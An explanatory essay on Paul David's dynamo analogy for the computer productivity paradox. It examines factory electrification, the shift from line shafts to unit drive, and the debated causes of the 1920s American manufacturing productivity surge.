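# Paul David's Dynamo Study: The Electrification Lag as a Model for AI Productivity

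## What did Paul David argue in 1990, and was he right about computers?

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Businesses were buying computers in large numbers, yet productivity was growing more slowly than a generation earlier. Economists came to call this the productivity paradox. In 1990 Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford University, offered an explanation from the history of electric power. Around 1900 electricity was just as visible, and its effect on factory productivity was just as hard to find. The gain arrived only in the 1920s. His short paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, got wide press coverage, and people now apply its argument to artificial intelligence.

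Two measures of productivity matter here. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital inputs combined, and economists calculate its growth as a remainder:

growth of output = (capital's share of costs × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of hours) + growth of TFP

Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 4 percent and hours by 1 percent, with capital making up 30 percent of costs. The inputs then account for 1.9 points of growth and TFP for the other 1.1, while labour productivity rises by 2 percent. A firm that buys more machines can raise its labour productivity without raising TFP. Growth in both measures had slowed by the time Solow wrote. Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reports that American labour productivity grew 2.9 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 and 1.1 percent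 afterwards, while TFP growth fell from 1.9 to 0.2 percent.

David classed the dynamo, a machine that turns mechanical rotation into electric current, with the steam engine and the computer as "general purpose engines". These are now usually called general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies that keep improving, are used across many industries and prompt further inventions in them. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, complain that published lists of these technologies, which run from the waterwheel to lasers, have grown too long to be believable. Electricity and computers, however, are uncontroversial examples.

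### The argument from the dynamo

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station opened in New York in September 1882. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* calls it the country's first commercial central station, a power plant that sells electricity to many customers. David noted that seventeen years later, in 1899, electric light reached 3 percent of American homes and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical drive in factories. Most of the economy did not yet use electricity in 1900, so an observer who had seen the lit-up city centres and electric trams would have been too early in looking for a jump in national productivity.

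Diffusion, the spread of a technology through its possible uses, then took about two more decades to reach the halfway mark. Electricity's share of the power driving factory machinery was 11 percent in 1904, just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about forty years after the first central power station opened.

David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, notes that a cost-saving technology adds most to TFP growth only after diffusion has passed 50 percent. If a new method cuts the cost of a unit of output by a fraction *s*, and a share *d* of output uses it, average cost falls to 1 − *sd* of its original level. If *d* follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, it rises fastest at one half, but productivity growth peaks slightly later because each further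 saving is a larger proportion of the reduced cost. With a saving of 20 percent, the peak comes at about 53 percent diffusion, where the technology adds nearly six times as much to annual productivity growth as it did at 5 percent. The result depends on the assumed curve and a constant saving per user, but it suggests that a long period of small gains followed by a surge is fairly ordinary.

David argued that electric power spread slowly mainly because the old plants still worked. A manufacturer with a usable steam or water-powered mill had to compare the full cost of a new electric factory with only the running cost of the existing one, since the money already spent on the old mill was gone either way. For years that comparison favoured keeping the mill. Many owners who did buy motors used them to turn their existing shafts and belts, which added equipment without changing how work moved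 through the building.

David also thought that the statistics missed much of the early benefit. Electric light was safer than gas, and electric trams replaced horse-drawn ones, but measures of national output largely left out such improvements in quality. Computers similarly let airlines take telephone reservations around the clock, which was convenient for customers but added nothing to the measured output of air travel.

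David found that this second explanation, mismeasurement, could account for only part of the slowdown. A commission on the American consumer price index had concluded that official figures overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, which meant that they understated output growth. David applied the entire correction to the years after 1966, when measured TFP growth had fallen to 0.04 percent a year from 1.45 percent in 1929–1966. Even on the implausible assumption that the errors began only in 1966, a gap of about 0.3 points remained. He also found that the shift towards services, where output is hard to measure, explained at most 12 percent of the slowdown in labour productivity.

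The argument therefore depends on diffusion, and the figures for computers did look like those of an early stage. Computers supplied 0.56 percent of the services that American businesses drew from their equipment in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990. By this measure, computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as electric motors in factories had around 1900. On David's reading, Solow had looked for the productivity surge some decades too early.

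### Triplett's objection and David's reply

Jack Triplett, a former chief economist of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, thought the comparison between computers and electricity failed on price. He calculated that the price of computing power had fallen by a factor of more than 2,000 in about 45 years. The price of electricity fell far less in its first decades. The price of a given amount of electric light dropped by more than 85 percent between 1883 and 1920, but two-thirds of that drop came from better bulbs.

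Triplett argued that the gap in prices made the two technologies spread in opposite orders. Mills beside streams kept their waterwheels because water power was cheaper than electricity, and electricity went first to things that had not been possible before, such as factories built away from rivers. Computers first replaced older ways of doing the same job. Mechanical calculators and punched-card sorters vanished quickly because no one could justify keeping them as computing got cheaper. New uses followed, and as the price kept falling, people used computers for less and less valuable tasks. This history is a problem for optimists, because if the most valuable uses came first, there may be no large payoff still to come.

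David replied with price figures. He cited the economist Daniel Sichel's estimate that the real price of computer services, hardware and software combined, fell by 7.9 percent a year between 1987 and 1993, and compared it with electricity prices at a similarly early stage. Real electricity prices fell by only 1.3 percent a year in 1892–1902, which does not help his case much, but they fell by 6.8 percent a year over the following decade and by 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. He concluded that prices gave no good reason to dismiss the parallel. More fundamentally, he argued that the dispute over prices missed the point, because the pace of such a change depends on how hard it is to alter the buildings, routines and organisation of work around the new machine.

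On prices alone, Triplett has the stronger argument. David's figures, compounded, put the price of electricity in 1920 at a little under a fifth of its 1892 level. Even at Sichel's slower rate, the price of computer services would fall to about one-fortieth of its starting level over 45 years. David matched the annual rates by choosing years when electricity was getting cheaper unusually fast.

It is less clear that the price of hardware was what mattered. Triplett himself cites research showing that software prices fell much more slowly than computer prices. And according to David, owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times the price of the machine, once support, training and upkeep were included. On that figure, halving the machine's price would cut the total cost by only about 5 percent. Studies of individual firms also suggested that hardware was only part of the expense.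 Computers at first seemed to earn extraordinarily high returns, but most of the excess disappeared when researchers accounted for the skilled staff, training and reorganisation that came with them.

Electricity is a poor test of whether reorganisation matters more than price, because the two moved together. David and Wright write that factory electrification gained momentum only after 1914–1917, when the real price of purchased power fell substantially, and they treat cheap power as one cause of the final push. Computers are the better test. Their price collapsed from the beginning and kept falling, yet productivity growth dropped after 1973 and stayed weak for about two decades, so lower prices were plainly not enough to raise it.

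David's point about serviceable old plant applies less well to computers. Triplett observed that businesses readily scrapped working computers after a few years. If something durable was holding businesses back, it was in the organisation, such as old software that nobody rewrote or office routines that predated the machines. David moved in this direction in 2000, when he described companies that had bought personal computers in quantity and then used them as mainframe terminals, much as factory owners had once hitched motors to their old shafts. The analogy is plausible, but the age of a routine is much harder to measure than the age of a factory.

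### What productivity did next

Productivity growth had already begun to revive when David wrote his reply in January 2000. He put recent growth in output per hour at around 2 percent a year and reported that even the optimists among academic economists preferred to wait and see. The economist Chad Syverson (2026) puts labour productivity growth at nearly 3.0 percent a year for 1995–2004. After nine years at that rate, output per hour is roughly 18 percent higher than it would be at the 1.1 percent that Triplett reported for the period after 1973.

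The boom then ended. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, describe a slowdown that cut productivity growth by half or more and reached every part of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Labour productivity growth in manufacturing fell after 2004 in 17 of the 20 countries with data, according to *The Slowdown in Manufacturing Productivity Growth* (2017). Syverson measures the latest US pickup from a rate of 1.5 percent, half that of the boom. A slowdown this widespread is hard to attribute to American firms or policy. It would fit a worldwide technology whose easy gains had run out, but the 2008 financial crisis fell in the same years, which makes the cause harder to identify.

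David was closer to right than the people who had dismissed the computer by 1990. He had said it was too soon to be disappointed, and within about five years productivity growth had more than doubled. Whether the delay matched the dynamo's depends on the starting date. The boom came a little over forty years after the first commercial computers appeared in the early 1950s, which is strikingly close to electricity's record. But in his reply to Triplett, David counted from the microprocessor, around 1971, which makes the delay about 24 years, far shorter than the electric motor's.

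It is also not entirely clear where the gains came from. David's argument requires that the *users* of a technology become more productive as they reorganise around it, but he noted that part of the revival in manufacturing came from the computer makers, whose quality-adjusted output was soaring as their prices dropped. *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues, found that output fell in manufacturing industries that used information technology intensively, and that employment fell faster still. Output per worker therefore rose, but industries that computers have made cheaper and better ought to be selling more. This counts against a simple story in which the factories caught up with the technology, though I would not generalise far from it, since more than 70 percent of private computer investment in the United States had gone into trade, finance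 and other services, where output is hardest to measure.

The parallel between electricity and computers looks weakest in how long the growth lasted. David and Wright see the 1920s as the start of an era of fast growth that lasted into the 1970s, while the computer boom lasted nine years. The economist Robert Gordon, in *Comments on Daniel Sichel's Review Article*, calls that boom a temporary recovery and puts average TFP growth since 1970 at about a third of its 1920–1970 rate. He argues that growth slowed because electricity and the internal combustion engine changed work and home life more thoroughly than digital technology has. If he is right, computers will not produce a comparable era of growth even with more time, because they are a less important invention.

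Syverson (2013), in *Will History Repeat Itself?*, compared labour productivity in the electrification and computer eras. He found that growth also slowed partway through electrification, at roughly the same stage as in 2004–2012, and then picked up again. The recent rise in American productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent could be the start of a similar second wave. However, growth is still well below its rate during the boom, and a similar pattern in two eras is weak evidence that the same process produced both.

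David had warned against relying on such resemblances, though he had found a close one himself. Between 1899 and 1914, the share of factory power that came from motors driving tools and machines on the shop floor grew by 26.2 percent a year. Between 1979 and 1997, the computer's share of equipment services grew by 26.4 percent a year. The second figure is less certain because the data ended in 1992 and he extrapolated the last five years. He thought such matches were "more likely than not to be just matters of coincidence" and did not show that the same mechanism was at work.

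David thought the history of the dynamo could legitimately show people in 1989 or 1990 that they were giving up on the computer too early. He denied that it showed a productivity surge had to come or when one would. The computer's path would depend on what firms and governments chose to do and on what people came to expect of it, and in 2000 most of those choices had yet to be made.

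## Why did factories take so long to gain from electric motors?

David's argument depends on how hard it was to rebuild a factory around electric power. The energy researcher Warren Devine had already traced this process through the engineering journals of the period in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). He found that most of the benefit came from rearranging the factory and only a little from cheaper power. An owner could replace a steam engine with a motor and keep the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. Rearranging the factory meant tearing them out, which was not profitable for most owners until the 1910s or later.

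### Four ways to power a factory

In a typical steam-driven factory, one engine turned all the line shafts, which were metal rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter countershafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned from morning until night, even when few machines were working, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room. Workers had to oil the shafts and shorten the belts as they stretched. Turning the shafting alone used an estimated one-third to three-quarters of the engine's power.

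Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, but most motors then produced less than one horsepower. Reliable larger motors arrived in 1885, and over the next decade some manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts. The mill gained access to cheap water power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor did not change. Small workshops could also save money this way, because small steam engines burned a lot of coal for the power they produced. In large plants, steam usually remained cheaper unless electricity could bring in water power from a distance.

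Group drive replaced the long shafts with short ones, each with its own motor. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, were probably the first large example, in the early 1890s. There, 43 motors turned 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each, in perhaps 40 workshops. The belts and countershafts remained, but one shop could shut down while the others worked, and each shop's shaft could run in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a Connecticut factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power from one long shaft.

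The bids for a cotton mill at Columbia, South Carolina, in 1893 show how new this idea was. The mill's owners needed to bring power across a canal from the river. Westinghouse and Siemens-Halske offered to generate direct current at the river for large motors that would turn ordinary line shafts. General Electric proposed seventeen 65-horsepower alternating-current motors, each driving a group of machines. These motors would hang from the ceiling, taking up no floor space, and would not throw sparks into air full of cotton lint. The owners accepted General Electric's bid, although it was the most expensive. The economic historian Will Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, calls Columbia the first all-electric mill and dates its opening to 1894.

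Unit drive gave each machine its own motor, usually mounted on the machine, and removed the overhead shafts altogether. At first the machines changed very little. A short belt or set of gears often connected the new motor to a tool designed for a line shaft.

Not all factories went through these arrangements in order. A longer version of the study, Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, notes that some firms undoubtedly went straight from steam to unit drive and that all four systems were probably in use at any given time. One shoe factory in Maine still used a motor to turn its line shafts in 1962.

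### What cheaper power was worth

Unit drive saved energy. In tests at the U.S. Government Printing Office, 13 presses driven as a group used 0.553 watt-hours per impression, against 0.485 when each had its own motor. With only five of the presses running, the group system used more than 0.83 watt-hours per impression, because the motor was still turning all the shafting. The individual motors used 0.485, a saving of over 40 percent.

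But this large saving applied to only a small part of production costs. Fuel or purchased power usually made up 0.5 to 3 percent of the total. Devine estimates that the full cost of driving machinery, including the equipment and its upkeep, was certainly below 10 percent and probably close to 5. At 5 percent, halving it would have cut production costs by only 2.5 percent.

The reported gains in output were much bigger. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports to technical meetings. He said output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. A 25 percent rise cuts the cost of those inputs per unit by a fifth. If they made up half of all costs and materials the other half, the product would cost 10 percent less to make, four times the saving from halving the cost of power.

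These figures came from people who promoted electric drive. Crocker was a leading advocate, and engineers who sold electrical equipment took part in the same discussions. Manufacturers disappointed by their new motors had less reason to report it. The reports also did not separate the effect of the motors from that of other improvements an owner made at the same time.

Damron provides a better test, using state records of individual North Carolina factories. He followed cotton mills through time and compared those that electrified with those that did not. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10 percent and TFP by about 9 percent. In a set of linked factories from other industries, output per worker rose by roughly 25 percent. This method cannot rule out that owners electrified just when they were improving other things. But the gains look real, and in cotton they were about half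 as large as the engineers had suggested.

### Where the extra output came from

Line shafts determined where machines could stand. Without line shafts, a manufacturer could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that a part moved from one to the next without doubling back. The potential savings were large. Damron cites a 1934 estimate that moving materials took more than 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill.

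Factories also gained from the clear space overhead. Before 1900, shafts and belts had kept overhead cranes out of almost every part of a factory except the floors where workers assembled large products. An engineer at an 1895 meeting observed that getting a heavy piece in and out of a machine often took longer than cutting it. With the shafts gone, a crane could do the lifting anywhere in the plant, and workers could carry portable power tools to pieces too large to move. The Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area.

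Buildings changed as well. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe single-storey factories where materials moved in a line from one end to the other. These factories were also cheaper to build, because they no longer had to support heavy shafting.

Some of the gain came from the machines themselves. Belts slipped under load, so a machine slowed down when it was working hardest. Most shafts offered only two or three speeds, so a worker often had to run a job more slowly than the machine allowed. An individual motor kept a steadier speed, and the operator could change speeds without leaving his work to shift a belt. Factories also became brighter and cleaner, since belts had blocked the light and stirred up greasy dust. A failed motor stopped only one machine, instead of a room or even the whole plant as a failed line shaft had.

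The historian E. B. Kapstein, whose case study Devine cites, argues that the Scovill Manufacturing Company of Waterbury, Connecticut, adopted unit drive mainly because it made expansion easier. The growing company could add machines and buildings without rehanging shafts or halting production.

Devine does not estimate how much each of these changes contributed. Damron tested a few of the possibilities with records from cotton mills. Electrified mills were no more likely to run a night shift, and they did not make noticeably more valuable goods from a pound of cotton. They had more spindles and more horsepower per worker, but this accounted for little of the gain. He concludes that the rest came from reorganising the mill. This is plausible, but he reaches it by elimination, and his records do not show where the machines stood.

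His comparison of fully and partly electric mills supports the same conclusion. Mills that used only electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills that used none. For mills that combined electricity with steam or water, the difference was about 1 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. We would expect this if motors did little good while the old power system stayed in place. However, this part of the study compares different mills with each other, and better-run mills may have been more likely to convert completely.

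### What held factories back

David thought the main reason for the delay was that much of the old equipment still worked. Consistent with this, the steam-powered mills in Damron's study, which had to buy coal, were more likely to electrify than water-powered mills, which cost little to run once the wheel or turbine was in place. Electric utilities also found it easier to sell power to firms putting up new buildings than to firms that already generated their own.

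Unit drive also needed far more motor capacity than group drive. Suppose ten lathes each draw 5 horsepower at full load but average only 1, because they often stand idle or do light work. Together they could run on a single 10-horsepower motor. Each lathe with its own motor would need 5 horsepower, for a total of 50. In practice, unit drive often required five to seven times the capacity of group drive, and small motors cost more per horsepower than large ones. Owners saved on shafting and on lighter buildings, but equipping a plant for unit drive usually still cost somewhat more.

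For years, the available machines were also poorly suited to motors. In 1901 toolmakers did not generally build machine tools to connect directly to a motor, and some tools ran only slightly better with one. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30 percent of their range. That year the engineer F. B. Duncan complained that this was not enough and that toolmakers needed to redesign their machines completely for motors. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a "trend".

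The type of current caused another difficulty. Direct-current motors could change speed easily, which suited general-purpose machine tools. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler but ran well at only one speed, and after 1895 utilities increasingly supplied alternating current. The problem eased as factories adopted specialised machines, which each did one job and needed only a narrow range of speeds.

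Goldfarb (2005), in *Diffusion of general-purpose technologies*, attributes the delay mainly to technical problems of this sort. He studied urban transit, printing and papermaking, and found that electrification generally went quickly once engineers had worked out how to apply motors in that industry. If he is right, the cost of reorganising a factory mattered less than David thought.

Technical difficulty cannot easily explain why some cotton mills electrified twenty years before others, because the mills faced much the same engineering problems. The Columbia mill was running entirely on electricity in 1894, yet only 5 percent of North Carolina's textile mills used any in 1905, rising to 83 percent by 1926.

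Access to power explains more of the difference. A factory beyond the reach of a utility's lines had to generate its own electricity, which usually meant running a steam plant. In 1909, 64 percent of the motor capacity in American factories ran on electricity generated by the factories themselves. Utilities then built larger stations around steam turbines, which produced power more cheaply as their size increased, and by 1919 utilities supplied 57 percent of motor capacity. Small firms gained the most, since many could not afford a power plant and had been renting shaft power along with their floor space. Damron finds that North Carolina factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity, but those between 30 and 70 kilometres away were no more likely to use it than those further away.

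Factories also needed help using electric power once they had it. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and install them free of charge. Its sales department employed engineers to show customers how to get more output from the motors, which suggests that the gains were not automatic.

New mills had no old engines to replace, so if old equipment had been the only obstacle, nearly all new mills in North Carolina would have chosen electricity well before 1915. The overwhelming majority did so only after that year. Expensive or unavailable power better explains the delay in the early years.

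Old factories and equipment seem to have been a bigger obstacle in the 1920s, when electricity was easier to get. Of the 136 North Carolina mills that opened after 1919, only 19 did not use electricity. Three of those had taken over an existing factory, and five were in towns with no electrified mills. In 1929 purchased electricity supplied 77 percent of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills, compared with 41 percent in Massachusetts, where the industry was much older.

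### How common was unit drive by 1929?

National figures from Devine's longer study show how quickly motors replaced steam and water power. They measure the capacity of the equipment that drove factory machinery, in thousands of horsepower.

| Year | Electric motors | All drive equipment | Electric share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1899 | 475 | 9,853 | 4.8% |
| 1909 | 4,582 | 18,563 | 24.7% |
| 1919 | 15,612 | 29,394 | 53.1% |
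| 1929 | 33,844 | 43,158 | 78.4% |

These figures measure electrification but not unit drive, because a motor turning an old line shaft counts the same as one mounted on a lathe.

These figures also measure capacity rather than work done, which probably exaggerates the change in the 1920s. If one factory has a 100-horsepower steam engine and an identical factory has 100 horsepower of motors in group drive, the electric share is 50 percent. If the second factory then switches to unit drive and installs 500 horsepower of motors, the share rises to 83 percent, although electricity is driving the same machines as before. Some of the rise from 53 to 78 percent may have happened this way.

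David used the spread of "secondary motors", meaning motors that drove tools and machines on the factory floor, as a proxy for unit drive. In Devine's tables, the same term means motors that ran on electricity the factory generated itself. These averaged 14.3 horsepower in 1919, compared with 9.3 for motors on purchased power. Devine associates them with group drive, so his figures for secondary motors are the wrong ones for tracking unit drive.

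Devine says that "no comprehensive data were ever collected" on which drive systems factories used. He uses three kinds of indirect evidence to conclude that unit drive became the most common form of electric drive only after the First World War.

Devine draws some of his evidence that unit drive spread late from the engineering literature. Engineers argued over group and unit drive at technical meetings from 1895 to 1904 without settling the matter. As late as 1926, F. H. Penney, an engineer at General Electric, still recommended group drive for many purposes. He thought individual motors seemed to predominate only among newly installed equipment. Devine also cites the slow redesign of machine tools and the late arrival of utility power, both of which would have kept unit drive from spreading much earlier.

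This is good evidence that unit drive was uncommon before the war, but much weaker evidence of how far it had spread by 1929. Penney was describing new purchases, and factories in 1926 also had many older machines. Utility power could run group motors as well as individual ones, so its arrival mainly helps to date electrification rather than the spread of unit drive.

The longer study also points to the falling size of motors, an argument the 1983 article leaves out. Unit drive needs many small motors, so the average size should have dropped as unit drive spread. The average for motors on purchased power did drop, from 9.3 horsepower in 1919 to 8.2 in 1929, but that is a modest fall for the decade in which unit drive is supposed to have taken over.

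## Did electrification cause the productivity surge of the 1920s?

Electrification probably contributed to the surge, but economists disagree about how much. Estimates of its share of the decade's TFP growth in American manufacturing range from about one-eighth to nearly half. David's own view also changed, and by 1999 he and Gavin Wright attributed the surge to electrification together with a sharp rise in wages.

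### How big was the surge?

TFP in American manufacturing grew by 0.2 percent a year between 1909 and 1919 and by 5.3 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, according to David and Wright. Growth then fell back to just under 2 percent. The economist John Kendrick, whose estimates they drew on, put the total rise over the 1920s at 76 percent in manufacturing, compared with 22 percent in the private economy as a whole and 14 percent in farming. (An annual rate of 5.3 percent compounds to 68 percent, so the two figures do not match exactly.)

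Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. The exception, transportation equipment, had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade. David and Wright take this breadth as a sign of a common cause. They use the economist Arnold Harberger's comparison of growth that lifts all industries together to yeast, and growth from unconnected local improvements to mushrooms. Harberger found that growth in the late twentieth century came from unconnected improvements, but growth in the 1920s seems to have lifted industries together.

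Slow growth in the 1910s exaggerates the jump in the 1920s. The First World War disrupted the 1910s, and David and Wright suggest that it delayed investment in unit drive, so some growth that would have come in that decade may have come in the 1920s instead. Productivity growth averaged about 2.75 percent a year over the two decades, still roughly four times the rate of 1889–1909.

In *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (2002), Ristuccia and Solomou used a statistical filter to separate the trend in labour productivity from the business cycle. They found that trend growth in the United States began to rise around 1906 and levelled off at a higher rate after 1924. Part of the rapid growth of the 1920s was cyclical, and the lasting increase in annual growth was only about 1 percentage point. The early start fits poorly with David's explanation,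 because steam and water still drove most factory machinery in 1906.

### Could diffusion alone produce it?

David's diffusion arithmetic, which puts the peak in TFP growth just past the halfway mark, can also test whether the surge was the right size. With *s* as the fraction saved on unit cost, *D* as the share of output made with electricity and *r* as the rate that sets how steeply the S-shaped curve rises:

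TFP growth = *s* · *r* · *D*(1 − *D*) / (1 − *sD*)

If electricity saves 30 percent and *r* is 0.15, it adds 0.2 percent a year to TFP when diffusion is at 5 percent, and 1.3 percent a year about 21 years later, when diffusion reaches 54 percent. The timing is realistic, since the actual electric share rose over almost the same range in the 20 years from 1899 to 1919.

Between 1919 and 1929 the electric share rose from 53 to 78 percent. If electricity cut costs by 30 percent, that increase would have raised TFP by about 10 percent over the decade, but measured TFP rose by 76 percent. Electricity would have had to cut costs by about 90 percent to account for the whole rise. These figures are illustrative, not estimates, but a 30 percent saving is already generous. A saving in line with the 9 percent TFP gain in the cotton mills Damron studied would have added only about 2 percent to TFP over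 the 1920s.

The gap narrows if the saving came from reorganising the factory rather than from the motor itself. Many factories that already had motors in 1919 still used group drive, and they could rearrange their machines in the 1920s without changing the electric share. In the extreme case, where no factory had gained anything by 1919 and every electric one had gained the full 30 percent by 1929, TFP would have risen by 31 percent, less than half of the measured total. The rest would have to come from savings that grew as engineers improved the machines, know-how that spread between firms, or causes other than electricity.

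### Did the industries with more motors gain more?

If electrification drove the surge, the industries that added the most motors should have accelerated the most. David tested this with a regression that estimated how closely each industry's acceleration in TFP growth followed the growth of its secondary-motor capacity. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of his 1990 article, reports that motors accounted statistically for about half of the 5-point acceleration. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, derives a similar figure of 2.4 percentage points of manufacturing's annual TFP growth in the 1920s from a later regression by David and Wright.

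Crafts describes this as the effect of unit drive, but the motor data cannot show that the gain came from putting a motor on each machine. Ristuccia and Solomou, who worked from census returns, use Devine's definition of secondary motors, which covers only those running on the plant's own electricity. The growth rates also suggest a narrow definition. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) reports that secondary-motor horsepower grew by 6.2 percent a year in the 1920s, while the capacity of all electric motors grew by nearly 8 percent. The secondary series therefore seems to omit many motors that ran on purchased power. A correlation with secondary motors is still evidence that electrification mattered.

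*Early twentieth century productivity growth dynamics* (David and Wright, 1999) traces the surge to a rise in output per unit of capital, which had previously been flat or falling. In the 1920s it rose in 15 of 17 major industry groups, and it rose more in industries that electrified more. When firms replace workers with machines, output per hour rises but output per unit of capital falls. In the 1920s, however, the industries with the largest gains in output per hour also tended to have the largest gains in output per unit of capital. Factories that saved on shafting, heavy buildings and idle machinery would show this pattern. Some of the capital had only moved to power companies, since a factory that bought its power no longer needed its own engines and boilers. David and Wright allowed for this by counting purchased energy as an input, and they still found that productivity growth accelerated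 by about 5 percentage points.

Bakker and colleagues used better data to repeat the comparison of industries. They rebuilt Kendrick's figures for 38 industries across the economy and adjusted hours of work for the rising education of the workforce, which Kendrick had largely missed. The surge still appeared after these corrections, with manufacturing TFP growth rising from zero in 1909–1919 to 4.7 percent a year in 1919–1929.

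The link between motors and productivity growth was weaker than David had reported. Across 19 manufacturing industries, each extra percentage point of annual growth in secondary-motor horsepower per hour worked was associated with 0.19 points more acceleration in TFP. Differences in motor growth explained 22 percent of the variation between industries. Bakker and colleagues treat this link as a measure of spillovers, meaning gains to the users of electricity beyond the return on their investment in it. They estimate that spillovers contributed 0.60 points of manufacturing's 4.73 percent annual TFP growth, or about 13 percent.

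Nineteen industries are too few to settle the question. The reported precision implies a 95 percent confidence interval from just above zero to about 0.37. If hours worked stayed roughly constant, multiplying the central estimate by the 6.2 percent growth in motor capacity gives a contribution of about 1.2 points a year, twice the published figure. The top of the interval gives 2.3 points, almost the same as the 2.4 that Crafts took from David and Wright. The newer data suggest a smaller effect but do not rule out the larger one.

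A comparison between industries also misses any effect that all of them shared. In this regression, productivity growth would still have accelerated by 2.4 points in an industry with no growth in motors per hour. Other causes may explain that acceleration, but electrification could account for some of it, for example if ideas about factory layout spread from electrified plants to the rest. The comparison could also overstate the effect of electrification, because industries that were thriving for unrelated reasons built new plants, and by the 1920s new plants usually had electric motors.

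Bakker and colleagues softened their conclusion as they revised the work. In an early version, *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, they denied that TFP growth came from a "yeast process" that began with a technology such as electricity. In the 2017 abstract, they still rejected spillovers as the driver of growth, although the paper's results included some for the 1920s. In the published article, *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019), they concluded that electricity and three other groups of "great inventions" were important, but less dominant than the leading inventions of the British industrial revolution had been. This conclusion allows for electricity as one cause among several.

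### What else changed in the 1920s?

David and Wright's second cause was higher wages. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the United States in the decade before 1914. The war cut off this immigration, and new laws in the 1920s kept it from resuming. Hourly wages in industry, relative to the general price level, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often.

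Electrification made steady workers more valuable because one careless operator could disrupt an integrated plant, and individual motors gave workers more control over their own machines. Employers in the more advanced industries began to look for high-school graduates. David and Wright think graduates were useful mainly because they could read instructions, handle numbers and keep learning new routines, not because school had taught them anything specific about the work.

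High wages alone did not produce a surge. Real wages in manufacturing rose by about 4.5 percent a year in both Britain and the United States between 1913 and 1924, but TFP growth accelerated far less in Britain. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more experience managing expensive labour and a better supply of educated workers.

The industries at the top of the table suggest other causes. Bakker and colleagues found TFP growth of 7.8 percent a year in petroleum and coal products, 7.6 percent in transport equipment, 7.0 percent in rubber and 6.8 percent in chemicals, compared with 2.4 percent in textiles. Cars and chemical processing clearly contributed much of the growth. How much of that growth to attribute to electrification depends partly on how the term is defined. David and Wright count the assembly line, mechanised materials handling and continuous chemical processing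 as part of electrification, because electric power or electric controls helped all three. They concede that much of the new handling equipment did not need electricity.

Bakker and colleagues give most of the credit to "creative destruction", the readiness of the American economy to let new firms and methods displace old ones. Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 4323* (2023) reproduces a passage by the economist Richard Langlois, who also prefers this explanation to electricity or the car. Creative destruction may well help to explain why American factories outperformed European ones. It explains less convincingly why growth jumped around 1920, since the main antitrust laws dated from 1890 and 1914, and several of Bakker and colleagues' examples come from the 1930s. It is also compatible with David's account, in which productivity rose as new electric plants displaced old ones that still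 worked.

### Did other countries have the same surge?

Britain had a smaller and later productivity surge than the United States. Its manufacturing TFP growth rose from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent in 1924–1937, and output per unit of capital increased in every manufacturing group. Growth was faster after 1929 than before. This timing fits the spread of cheap power, because Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933.

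David and Wright's preferred estimates show Japanese manufacturing TFP growing by 2.2 percent a year in 1908–1920, 4.3 percent in 1920–1930 and 2.2 percent in 1930–1938. Some of this growth came from workshops that had never used steam and could now mechanise with small motors. Japanese match makers, for instance, survived competition from a Swedish trust by installing German machines with small electric motors. Such firms had no line shafts to remove, and their gains came from replacing handwork.

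The timing of Japan's surge is uncertain, however. David and Wright acknowledge an older set of estimates in which TFP grew more slowly in the 1920s than in the years before and after. Ristuccia and Solomou found that Japanese labour productivity grew by only 0.4 percent a year in 1916–1927 and then by 3.1 percent a year in 1927–1938, which would place most of the surge in the 1930s.

David and Wright also argue that countries which electrified later did so faster, because they could adopt a mature technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. They say electricity's share of factory power in Britain had roughly caught up with the American share by the late 1930s, and that Japan's conversion was more complete than America's by 1930. Ristuccia and Solomou reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that American factories used about three times as much electricity per worker as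 British or German ones for much of the interwar period, and that by 1938 Britain and Germany had only reached the American level of the early 1920s.

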